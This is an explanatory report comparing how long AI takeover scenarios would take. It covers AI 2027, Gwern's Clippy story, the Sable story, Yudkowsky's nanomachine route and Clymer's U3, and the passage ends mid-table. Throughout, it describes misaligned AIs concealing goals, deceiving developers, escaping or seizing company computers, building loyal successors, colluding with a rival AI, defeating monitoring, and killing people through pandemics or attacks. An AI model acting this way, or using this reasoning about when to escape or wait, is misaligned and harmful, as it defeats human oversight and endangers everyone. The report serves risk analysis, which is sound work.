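# How long an AI takeover would take: stages and durations in published scenarios

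## How the length of a takeover plan is measured

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. The worry dates from the first years of computer science, when Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review by 96 experts for governments, found that some specialists consider a loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest chance but want attention paid to it because the harm could be so great. Accounts of how long a takeover would take range from hours to decades, and in those that take decades, nobody living through it could name the day it happened.

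Most of these accounts concern misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such goals can arise by accident. In one experiment that Bengio describes, researchers rewarded a program for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was in the same spot at first, so the program learned to go to that spot. When the coin was somewhere else, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. That did no harm, but a far more capable system with a wrong goal might. A threat model is an account of how the harm could come about, including who acts, by what route and under what conditions. A scenario is a threat model told as a story, with events in order.

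### Active and passive loss of control

Humans could lose control with or without any effort on the AI's part. In what Bengio calls active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to systems that work too fast or too opaquely for anyone to check, or they stop checking systems they could check, because they trust the results and no rule requires them to look. Competition also encourages delegation, since a company or government that delegates less than its rivals may fall behind.

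Researchers have mostly studied active loss of control. The loss-of-control chapter in the second edition of the safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only active cases, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out passive ones. Passive scenarios tend to be the slow ones, so there is less research on the longest timescales than on shorter ones.

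Loss of control is a wider idea than takeover, in which AI systems hold the power to decide what happens to everyone else. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that copied itself from machine to machine could meet that definition without controlling anything important. Computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without stopping the internet from working.

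### What "long" can mean

Someone who calls a takeover plan long may have any of four quantities in mind.

*Elapsed time* is the calendar time from the start to the end of a scenario, or of one part of it. For growth, authors often give a *doubling time* instead, which is the time a quantity such as the number of robots takes to double. With a constant doubling time *d*, growth from *N*₀ to *N* takes *d* × log₂(*N*/*N*₀). Going from a thousand robots to a million takes about ten doublings, which is about five years if each doubling takes six months and about twenty months if each takes two months.

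The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a system must foresee and aim for results when it chooses what to do now. *Waiting time* is how long a system holds back and behaves as people want until conditions favour it. A long wait does not always require a long planning horizon. Bengio gives the example of a dog that learns from scolding to stay off the sofa only when its owner is at home. If the owner works from home for a year, the dog stays off the sofa all year and climbs on it the first morning the owner leaves for the office. Throughout that year, the dog only has to notice that someone is home and foresee a scolding within seconds. A forester who plants oaks for timber also waits, for most of a century, but needs a long planning horizon because the reason for planting is the eventual harvest.

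An AI system could wait in either way, and the difference concerns its motives as well as its abilities. Developers train systems over *episodes*, periods of activity over which the training process adds up a system's reward. A system whose aims end with the episode has no reason to start a plan that would produce results only after the episode ends.

The last quantity is the *number of stages*. A quick plan can have more stages than a slow one. Counting them requires a rule that specifies where the count starts and ends.

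### Where the clock starts and stops

Throughout this report, the measured period starts when a system first acts on aims it conceals. In a passive scenario, where there may be nothing to conceal, it starts at the first large transfer of decisions to AI. What counts as "large" is a matter of judgement, and that judgement can change the length of a passive scenario by years. Both starting points leave out the time people spend building the system beforehand. A storyteller can give an exact date for the first act on concealed aims, but real developers might learn of it late or never.

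There are three candidates for the end.

The *point of no return* is the moment after which humans could no longer regain control, whether or not they know it. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that this is the date to plan around, because it may fall years before anything conspicuous, such as the deployment of superhuman AI. He defined it more broadly, as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it by much. One of his examples is persuasion technology that leaves the public too divided to take the problem seriously. Under his definition, the point of no return could come before any AI system has hidden anything, which would give the takeover a negative length. The narrower definition, based on loss of control, mostly avoids this problem but can still be hard to apply. Kokotajlo allowed that influence over the future might be lost gradually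 over several years, which would make any single date an approximation.

*Open seizure* is the moment when the AI systems stop obeying or act openly against humans. Its date would be the easiest of the three to identify, though in a passive scenario it may never happen. *Self-sufficiency* is the state in which AI systems can power, repair and reproduce their hardware without human workers. A system that got rid of people before then would eventually lose its electricity.

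An invented case shows how much the choice of endpoint matters. A misaligned system hides its aims and spends six months earning its developers' trust, then four months training a successor with the same aims. Over the next fourteen months, the successor gains authority over so many companies and ministries that nobody could dislodge it, which puts the point of no return at month 24. It then starts directing the construction of factories that need no workers. At month 30 the systems stop taking orders, although people still run the mines and power stations. The factories can replace those people at month 60. The takeover lasted two years if measured to the point of no return, two and a half if measured to open seizure, and five if measured to self-sufficiency. The order of these endpoints can also vary. An author who thinks an open break is too risky while the machines still need workers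 will put self-sufficiency before open seizure.

### Counting stages

A stage is a part of a scenario whose result a later part needs. If the later parts could have happened without an event, that event is not a stage, even if the scenario describes it at length. Different routes to the same result count as one stage. Two parts that run at the same time both count if something later needs both, but only the slower one adds to the elapsed time. The total time is the sum of the durations along the longest chain of stages that depend on one another.

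The invented case has three stages up to the point of no return (trust, successor, authority) and a fourth, industry, up to self-sufficiency. The open break at month 30 is not a stage, provided the construction would have continued without it. The number of stages depends on how finely someone divides the story. "Gaining authority" could be one stage or a dozen appointments, each of which made the next possible, so a comparison of two scenarios is fair only if both are divided about equally finely.

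The *limiting stage* is the longest stage that nobody can shorten, skip or run alongside the others. In the invented case, it is the industrial stage, at 36 months, if the plan is measured to self-sufficiency. If the plan is measured only to the point of no return, it is the stage of gaining authority, at 14 months. Each condition in the definition can change the answer. Heavier investment might halve the construction time. A system that could keep using human workers indefinitely might skip construction altogether. If people had begun building such factories for their own commercial reasons while the first system was still earning trust, much of the 36 months would have added no time to the plan.

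### Length and date

How long a takeover lasts is a separate matter from when it happens. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). Days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down. These estimates all concern dates, and they are consistent with a takeover that lasts an afternoon in 2029 or one that is already under way.

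If no takeover has begun, a date does set a maximum length, because one that is complete by November 2029 will have taken at most three years. Anyone who accepts the warning but believes that some stage must take a decade therefore has to suppose that this stage has already started or that it comes after the end point Christiano has in mind. His definition suggests the second. In the lecture that Wells quotes, a takeover is a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. The world could pass that point of no return while factories still need workers. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported the same lecture as suggesting that AI may *try* to take over within three years, which dates an attempt and leaves its success open.

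### What scenarios are evidence of

Every duration in this literature comes from a reasoned story, because nobody has observed an AI takeover or timed one in an experiment. Some of these stories were prepared much more carefully than others. Some are a few paragraphs that illustrate a mechanism. AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and others, draws on forecasts of technical trends and on tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems. Such exercises can turn up moves that a lone author would miss, but they are a poor guide to how long a real ministry takes to hand over a decision.

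Bengio judged in 2025 that researchers had laid out the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes", and a year later Bengio and colleagues still listed the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps. Laboratory studies test whether AI systems have the traits that a takeover would need, but even flawless ones would not show whether a takeover would take a month or ten years. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight such traits, among them strategic deception and autonomous replication, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and is based on models from mid-2025 or earlier, which are well behind current ones.

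A scenario's claims about which events must come before others deserve much more weight than the dates it gives. Readers can test claims about order against what people already know about factories, software or governments.

### Families of scenario

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) compared seven prominent scenarios using three variables: speed (whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow in increments), whether one system takes over or many do, and alignment (what went wrong with the goals). An outer alignment failure means that the objective developers used in training was a bad stand-in for what people wanted. In an inner failure, the system ended up with some other objective, as the coin program did. Clarke and Martin also considered agency, the capacity to pursue large aims through long-term plans, but all seven scenarios involve highly agentic systems,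 so it does not distinguish them.

| Scenario | Capability growth | Systems in control | Failure of goals | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Sudden | One | Outer or inner | After the system's rapid rise to superintelligence |
| Flash economy | Sudden, over months | Many | Outer | By the second year |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer | No distinct moment |
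| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | Outer | Earlier than in part 1 |
| Production web | Gradual | Many | Outer, and cruder | Earlier still |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner | During a crisis such as a war or a major cyberattack |
| Soft takeoff | Gradual | One that outgrows its rivals | Outer or inner | Once that system can defeat all opposition |

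Christiano wrote the alignment failure story and both parts of *What failure looks like*. The researcher Andrew Critch wrote the flash economy and the production web, and Kokotajlo wrote the soft takeoff.

Speed in this table means how fast AI improves, which is a poor proxy for how long the takeover lasts. The flash economy counts as fast because several systems become superintelligent within months. Yet its first year looks wonderful to the people in it, with free housing and food for many, and resistance becomes futile only in the second year. Its duration is therefore closer to that of the covert takeovers that last one to three years in some scenarios than to that of the brain in a box. Part 1 of *What failure looks like* is at the long end of the range. It describes an early version of what researchers now call gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions piecemeal and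 no system ever needs to seize anything.

Experts at the time did not favour one family of scenarios. Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among possible causes. On average, the researchers gave 16% to the brain in a box, 18% to part 1 of *What failure looks like*, 16% to part 2, and the rest to war, misuse and other causes.

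Slow and fast scenarios also need different explanations. A slow scenario needs a reason why people keep deploying AI for years while the signs of trouble mount, and the usual reason is competition. In a fast scenario people have no time to respond, so the writer has to make it believable that a system could become so capable, so quickly, that nobody can stop it.

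## Takeovers in hours to months

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known argument that an AI could quickly become capable enough to take over. Bostrom distinguished three speeds of "takeoff", a machine's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

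### Takeoff and takeover

The argument starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself, so effort grows with its ability. If effort is proportional to ability *I*, say *kI*, and recalcitrance stays at *R*, then ability doubles every *R* ln 2 / *k*. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

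The weak point in this argument is how a project reaches the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. This feedback is far too weak to cause an explosion, because the equation gives explosive growth only once a project produces most of its own inputs. The guide questions whether the book has shown why an AI project would reach that point so soon.

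Bostrom treats the takeover itself as a separate sequence of four phases, which *Superintelligence 8*, a later guide in the series, summarises. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that becomes more and more useful for improving itself (pre-criticality). The AI then takes over that work and becomes superintelligent (recursive self-improvement). Next it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it needs to (covert preparation). Finally it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition (overt implementation).

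None of these phases has a stated duration. If the takeover is timed from when a system first acts on concealed aims, pre-criticality is not counted. The whole takeoff may not be counted either, if the system has nothing to conceal until it is superintelligent. A two-day takeoff could be followed by ten years of covert preparation or by an afternoon of it. The point of no return would come by the start of overt implementation, since a system that humans could still stop would have a reason to keep hiding.

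### Manufacturing without an industry

Covert preparation could be short if the system did not need conventional factories. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had long used such an example and described it again in *AGI Ruin* (2022). A sufficiently capable AI gets internet access and orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories. It pays or persuades someone who does not know that an AI is involved to do the first assembly. The product is a microscopic factory that builds better machinery, which then builds machines about the size of bacteria. These run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements in the air, so they need no mines, power stations or workers. They spread around the world unnoticed and then kill everyone at once.

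Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would find something at least as effective. By the counting rule, the scenario has about five stages: access, design, first assembly, replication and attack. He gives a time only for the attack, in which everyone "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

Replication is the easiest of the others to estimate. If the first machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and the plan needs a million tonnes of them, their total mass must grow by a factor of 10²⁴, which takes about 80 doublings. Algae can double in less than a day, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website of Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It*. At one doubling a day, the growth takes eleven weeks. At one an hour, a rate imagined in the book, it takes a little over three days.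 Shortages of energy or material would slow the growth, but replication alone is unlikely to make the plan take many years.

*AGI Ruin* offers only an analogy for the remaining step, the design and manufacture of the first machine. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed everything humans had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. However, the rules of Go are completely known, so AlphaZero could simulate every practice game perfectly using almost no resources. An AI designing a new kind of machine would have no such simulator for any physics and chemistry it did not yet understand.

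### Two stories with dates

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) uses lengths of time as headings, from "1 Second" to "1 Century". At about three in the morning, during an overnight training run, an experimental AI acquires a concept of itself as an agent in the world. It has read internet text about an evil AI called Clippy, begins to suspect that it *is* Clippy, and behaves as Clippy would. By the time the researcher who started the run wakes up, the AI has copied itself to an outside computer.

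Over a long weekend, the AI steals money, rents computing power and breaks into about a billion devices. On Monday it starts arguments online to distract researchers and officials, and destroys a powerful government AI that has worked out what is happening. By Thursday it has trained a much more capable successor, while people are shutting down large parts of the internet to try to stop the takeover. After one month, its computers are safe from everyone on Earth. The scenario's sections for a year, a decade and a century are blank.

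The story covers about six stages in a month: escaping, acquiring money and computing, spreading en masse, removing the rival, training a successor, and building new physical machinery. Training the successor would ordinarily have taken decades on the stolen devices, but it takes days because the AI has discovered a better training method. Tiny self-replicating machines appear at the end of the first week. Gwern dates nearly everything that happens on computers but gives no time for inventing or building these machines, which is the stage a sceptic would most like to see dated.

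Just after its escape, the AI considers lying low. It calculates that a stealthy approach over a few years or even decades would have better odds, provided that nobody has noticed it. But it exists as a single copy, and anyone who has noticed could destroy it by deleting that copy. It therefore chooses speed, although the researcher is asleep and no alarm has gone off. If it had known that nobody had noticed, the same system with the same abilities would have followed one of the longest plans in the published scenarios.

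Yudkowsky and Soares tell a slower story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, overnight on hard mathematical problems. The run lasts 16 hours and uses 200,000 AI chips, according to SuperSummary's study guide. A person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many words as Sable thinks vectors in that time, according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's notes on how its video version differs from the book. During the run, Sable concludes that it could achieve more without its constraints. It withholds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, to avoid attracting attention.

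Sable does a great deal of thinking in one night, but its takeover then lasts about three years. Days after the run, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and Sable steals a copy of itself. Copies of a smaller version then spend two months gathering money, contacts and influence. Three months after that, rival AI projects become Sable's main concern, and it sabotages those it can reach. It can't reach some military projects, so it arranges a pandemic, which weakens humanity while letting Sable choose whom to save. Six months later, a tenth of the world's population is dead. Over the next two years, the disease returns in another form, and robots replace the workers who die. Sable then finally understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself. It becomes superintelligent soon afterwards and develops molecular factories in about a week.

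Sable is delayed by an alignment problem of its own, which the faster stories leave out. Further training would change its goals, and it is not clever enough to rewrite itself by hand while preserving them. It therefore has to take over much of the world with roughly the abilities it started with. Its takeover is closer in length to the covert one in Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* than to anything in *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the story's ending as a prediction, not its dates.

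### What keeps a fast plan short

The shortest plans combine a sudden gain in ability, a need for very few people's consent, and a source of physical power that requires little industry. Their speed depends heavily on each of these. Suppose a system becomes superintelligent in three days and takes four more to recruit an unwitting helper. It then spends four weeks designing and testing tiny machines, which multiply for another week, so the whole plan takes six weeks.

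| Assumption removed | What takes its place | New total |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 6 weeks |
| Sudden gain in ability | Three years at a lower level, as in the Sable story | About 3 years |
| Few humans needed | Fourteen months of gaining authority over companies and ministries | About 15 months |
| Little industry needed | Five years of building robots, from a thousand to a million, doubling every six months | About 5 years |
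| All three | All of the above, one after another | About 9 years |

The replacement figures are illustrative, and some of the work could overlap. If all three replacements ran in parallel, the total would be five years instead of nine. But if even one assumption failed, the plan could no longer be completed in months.

Authors defend their assumptions about an AI's ability at greatest length, and usually take for granted that enough ability brings power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned this in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans great power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not in control. If Davis is right, a two-day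 takeoff might not lead to a takeover. The comparison is less reassuring for a system that can do research and write software, because elephants cannot use their extra intelligence to make new tools.

Hardly anyone in these scenarios makes an important decision knowing what is at stake. Yudkowsky's route needs one person to do some laboratory work. Gwern's AI needs a few sales representatives to raise its spending limits after a video call. Slow human procedures also help Gwern's AI. When the government AI warns that someone must shut everything down immediately, the managers who read the warning have no authority to do so. They order a second analysis to rule out a false alarm, and the attack comes during the audit. But slow procedures would delay a plan that needed a ministry's approval, because it would have to wait for budgets, contracts and perhaps elections, which an AI could not speed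 up by thinking faster.

### How far thought can replace experiment

The assumption that an AI could easily gain physical power is the most disputed of the three, because someone must first invent the machines. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls a takeoff within hours or days absurd, arguing that scientific and engineering projects do not work on such short timescales. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that faster thinking would not speed up progress much because progress would soon have to wait for slower processes.

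A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Let *W* be the thinking that a project needs at human speed, *s* the factor by which the AI thinks faster, *n* the number of experiments that must follow one another because each depends on the last, and *t* the length of each experiment. If the thinking and the experiments alternate, the project takes

*T* = *W*/*s* + *n* × *t*

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* puts *s* at 10,000 or more, which reduces ten years of thinking to about nine hours. If the project also needs fifty successive two-week experiments, it still takes almost two years, and making the AI another hundred times faster would save less than a day. This limit is similar to Amdahl's law in computer science, which Gwern uses to explain why the government AI, which has to pass its reasoning through human checkers, is so slow to raise the alarm.

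Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests, but they think it could make both *n* and *t* small. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, suggests running many complicated tests at once, using extensive reasoning to untangle the results, and building devices that test things much faster than an outside laboratory could. Simulation also helps by eliminating bad designs before anyone makes them. With five successive experiments of two days each, the same project would take less than eleven days. Sable's week of molecular engineering depends on savings like these, since its experiments run in parallel and parts that small have very little distance to move.

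How many trials an AI could skip depends on what people have already measured. *AGI Ruin* cites protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its sequence. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely solved it, though critics had doubted that even a superintelligence could do so without enormous computers. But AlphaFold could replace a great many experiments because it had learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. Nobody has built machines of diamond-like strength, so an AI designing them would have no comparable record to learn from or to check a simulation against.

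*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an investigation of Yudkowsky's route, draws on a consultation with the physicist Philip Moriarty about the experimental side of mechanosynthesis, which means building things by positioning individual atoms or molecules. An AI relying on mechanosynthesis could need years just to obtain the instruments and starting materials, however good its designs were. A path that stayed close to biology would have a better start, because living cells already contain machinery that assembles proteins to specification, and biologists have studied it for decades. Yudkowsky's route begins with biology, but most of its uncertain trials come after it moves beyond biology.

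*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* also cites a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that every book ever written could fit into a speck of matter one two-hundredth of an inch wide. The supplement reasonably uses this as evidence that people can foresee a technology from physics alone. The example gives less support to the idea that such a technology can be built quickly. More than sixty years later, the storage element in a two-terabyte memory card is wider than Feynman's speck and holds one fifty-seventh as much data as he calculated the speck could. Some of those years went on thinking, which an AI could speed up, and some on using each generation of tools to build the next, but nobody has worked out how much time went on each.

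Very few people have tried to estimate how long AI workers would take to develop a particular technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes that some researchers define one technology precisely, specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take. Until somebody does this for molecular manufacturing, four weeks and ten years are both guesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, takes a position in between, predicting that AI researchers will compress decades of technological development into years or months. For machinery with no close precedent, that range is easier to defend than days. A secret project would also risk being noticed with every additional order, delivery and failed test.

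### Defeating humans and living without them

The objection about experiments applies mainly to new machinery, and a system might defeat humans without any. Gwern's AI destroys its rival with drones that people had already built, and Sable uses a disease. Neither needs its own industry at that point, though Sable needs an outside laboratory. Either AI would still need someone to run the power stations afterwards.

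In the Sable story, the AI takes several times as long to become independent of humans as it does to defeat them. Humans have arguably lost by the time of the outbreak, at least five months after the overnight run. They never learn who their opponent is, and they devote every AI chip in the world to running Sable's smaller version because it designs the treatments. Sable still relies on human workers, alongside a growing number of robots, until its breakthrough at about three years. In Gwern's story, humans have probably lost within the week, and the machines can do without them at an unstated point before the end of the month.

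*AGI Ruin* reverses the order. The AI's self-replicating machines first give it an industry that doesn't depend on humans, and then serve as a weapon. The attack can be over in a second, with nothing left to build afterwards. Because both the industry and the weapon come from the same invention, the plan is very short if that invention takes weeks. If it takes ten years, the AI could perhaps still defeat humans early by other means, but it would then have to keep enough of them alive and working, as Sable does. Otherwise, it would have to delay open conflict until ordinary robots could replace them.

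## Covert takeovers over one to three years

An AI system with no quick route to self-replicating machines could still take over by staying where it is, doing good work and letting people give it what it needs. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed story of this kind. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AI systems, each doing more of the research that leads to the next. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain's Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned. It wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it hardly cares what people want.

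### The race ending of AI 2027

The clock starts in September 2027, when Agent-4 first acts on goals that it hides from OpenBrain.

| Date | Months from start | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to November 2027 | 0–2 | Agent-4 hides its goals and designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it | 1. Loyal successor |
| November 2027 | 2 | Agent-5 gains autonomy inside OpenBrain | 2. Autonomy in the company |
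| December 2027 | 3 | Agent-5 begins advising leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders | 3. Government trust |
| 2028 | 4–15 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, the military deploys it, and people build robot factories under its direction | 4. Industry |
| 2029 | 16–27 | Agent-5 and the Chinese AI give way to a joint successor, Consensus-1, while the factories keep multiplying | 5. Bargain with the rival |
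| Late 2029 to mid-2030 | 27–33 | Consensus-1 keeps expanding and waits | None |
| Mid-2030 | 33 | Consensus-1 attacks and kills almost everyone within hours | 6. Open seizure |

This makes six stages if the attack counts as a stage, as it did for Yudkowsky's route. The public release is not a stage because, although it transforms the economy, Agent-5 gets its factories through the military. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Both governments then create special economic zones where an AI does the planning and ordinary regulations do not apply. The military deployment and the factories count as one stage because Agent-5 uses the deployment to get the factories. Counting them separately would make seven stages.

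The bargain with the Chinese AI counts as a stage because attacking humanity would be much riskier with a rival AI in charge of China's robots. The two systems reach a secret understanding in 2028. In 2029 their governments sign an apparent peace deal that replaces both countries' AIs with Consensus-1, which people believe will serve both nations but which actually serves the two AIs. The bargain adds no time to the plan, since the factories need most of 2029 anyway. The wait at the end does not count as a stage, because by late 2029 everyone in the story knows that the machines could overpower humans if they tried.

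The length of the takeover therefore depends on the endpoint. It takes about three months to reach December 2027, which the authors describe as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and about 33 months to reach the point where the AI openly seizes power. During the thirty months in between, humans have already lost control, but most of them are delighted with how things are going. Poverty ends, most diseases become curable, and people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery.

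Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, later gave a figure of "a year or two" for the same change, from a basically normal world to one under a superintelligence's complete control (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). That is longer than three months mainly because it starts from the normal world, well before any AI hides anything.

### Losing control in three months

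Building a loyal successor takes Agent-4 about two months, longer than either of the next two stages. It has to give a more capable system the goals it wants that system to have, which its own developers failed to do. It simplifies the problem by giving Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaving the details for later. Agent-4's 300,000 copies, each working at sixty times human speed, do about three million researcher-years of work in those two months. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, the humans have perhaps ten alignment researchers with access to the project, plus many older AI systems whose judgement they can't rely on.

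Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, discussed this stage in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Lifland was most confident in the explanation that far more effort goes into the problem when Agent-4 works on it, probably at least a thousand times as much. It may also be easier for an AI to pass on goals it already has than for people to instil different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more trouble at this stage, and the AI in their scenario, Sable, cannot safely redesign itself for almost three years. If Agent-4 had the same difficulty, the first stage alone would last about as long as the whole race ending.

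People get one good chance to stop the plan. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the press. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, largely because DeepCent is only two months behind. In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 against. Investigators then catch Agent-4 in a series of lies and OpenBrain shuts it down, so the attempted takeover lasts a month or two.

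If the vote favors Agent-4, the next two stages take only weeks, because the people in charge already want to hand over more work. AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is more plausible for the outcome than for the date, because bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Defense Department's adoption of OpenBrain's systems earlier in the scenario, and a typical lobbyist would run into the same rules a year later. Agent-5 needs either extraordinary political skill or officials frightened enough of China to skip the usual steps if it is to become a cabinet adviser in about a month.

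The December date also depends on what people are willing to do. During that month they could probably still switch Agent-5 off, and it needs a few more months to become a trusted adviser to most senior officials. Nothing physical changes at New Year, but from then on there is no realistic prospect that anyone with the authority to stop Agent-5 will want to. A reader who cares about whether people *could* stop it might put the point of no return in mid-2028, when OpenBrain's monitoring no longer works at all, or later still, when the military depends on Agent-5. The first interval would then be nine months or more, even though the events in the story would be the same.

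### Why Agent-5 declines a coup

In *AI 2027*, there is so much disruption in December 2027 that Agent-5 could plausibly create a pretext and seize power openly. It decides against this because people might still be able to shut it down. The footnotes add that Agent-5 by then cares much more about reliability than speed. Humans still have the advantage in the physical world, including nuclear weapons, and a failed coup could stop Agent-5 permanently or set it back for a long time. Most of what it wants is in space, and if it starts colonising space a few years late, it loses only a tiny fraction of the resources it could ever reach.

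The same caution keeps Agent-4 from escaping at the beginning. In many older stories, including Gwern's, the AI copies itself out of the company as soon as it can. Lifland told AXRP that an escaped system would probably lose. The leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so their own AIs would improve faster than an escaped one, and each extra copy would raise the chance that somebody noticed. An AI that stays can use the company's computers, and soon the company's leaders, and then the government's, start asking for its advice.

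The paper does not treat this as settled and lists some reasons a misaligned system might escape after all: it might be unable to make its successor loyal, the consequences of getting caught might be mild if the company is in a hurry, and copies outside could act without waiting for human approval. The first reason is especially important for the length of the takeover, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it with a system it cannot influence will not be there to carry out a long covert plan.

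### Why its successor keeps waiting

Avoiding a coup in 2027 does not explain why the attack comes as late as 2030. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland what such a capable AI would be doing for two whole years. Lifland answered mainly that the AI wants to be extremely sure it has a self-sufficient base. It also sees little danger in waiting, because it already has the situation under control and the remaining risks are things like a solar flare or an asteroid.

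Lifland admitted that this could be a slightly odd combination. The AI has to be very confident that humans will not take back control, but not yet confident that its own industry would survive without them. The combination makes more sense given Agent-5's experience. It can judge politicians from thousands of hours of conversation with them, but it has no comparable experience of running mines, power stations and chip factories without human help, and can get it only by building them.

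*Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, also bases the date on industry. It says a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. In the story, however, the industry seems to be ready somewhat sooner. By the end of 2028 the factories are making a million new robots a month. By late 2029 people know they are obsolete, and the few who still trade with the robot economy do jobs such as collecting old equipment for scrap. Consensus-1 still waits "unusually long (by human standards)", because more power means a better chance of success.

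Consensus-1 finally attacks because it runs short of land. By early 2030 the robots have filled the special zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until it finds them too much of an obstacle. So perhaps six of the 33 months were unnecessary for its survival. That estimate is rough because AI 2027 doesn't date self-sufficiency, and Lifland said the team had not thought much about the precise timing. The scenario is firmer about the order, in which the AI gains control, then builds up industry, then attacks. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, since keeping people alive would take very little of its resources.

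### Clymer's story: the attack comes first

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer's story begins much the same way but reverses the last part. A company called OpenEye has a system, U3, whose goals drift during training in ways no one can see. In late 2025 U3 starts to plot. At first it waits, because OpenEye is already working hard to make it more capable.

| Date | Months from start | What happens | Stage |
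|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to March 2026 | 0–3 | U3 hides its goals, earns trust and becomes far more capable | 1. Patience |
| March 2026 | 3 | U3 breaks with OpenEye in secret and takes control of its computers | 2. Control of the company's computers |
| March to mid-2026 | 3–7 | U3 gathers money, computing power, human helpers and hidden bases | 3. Outside resources |
| March to mid-2026 | 3–7 | U3 prepares an attack | 4. Preparation |
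| Mid-2026 to January 2027 | 7–13 | U3 attacks and then fights the surviving armed forces; 3% of people are left alive | 5. Defeat of humanity |
| 2027 to 2031 | 13–61 | U3 rebuilds industry until robots outnumber human workers | 6. Industry |

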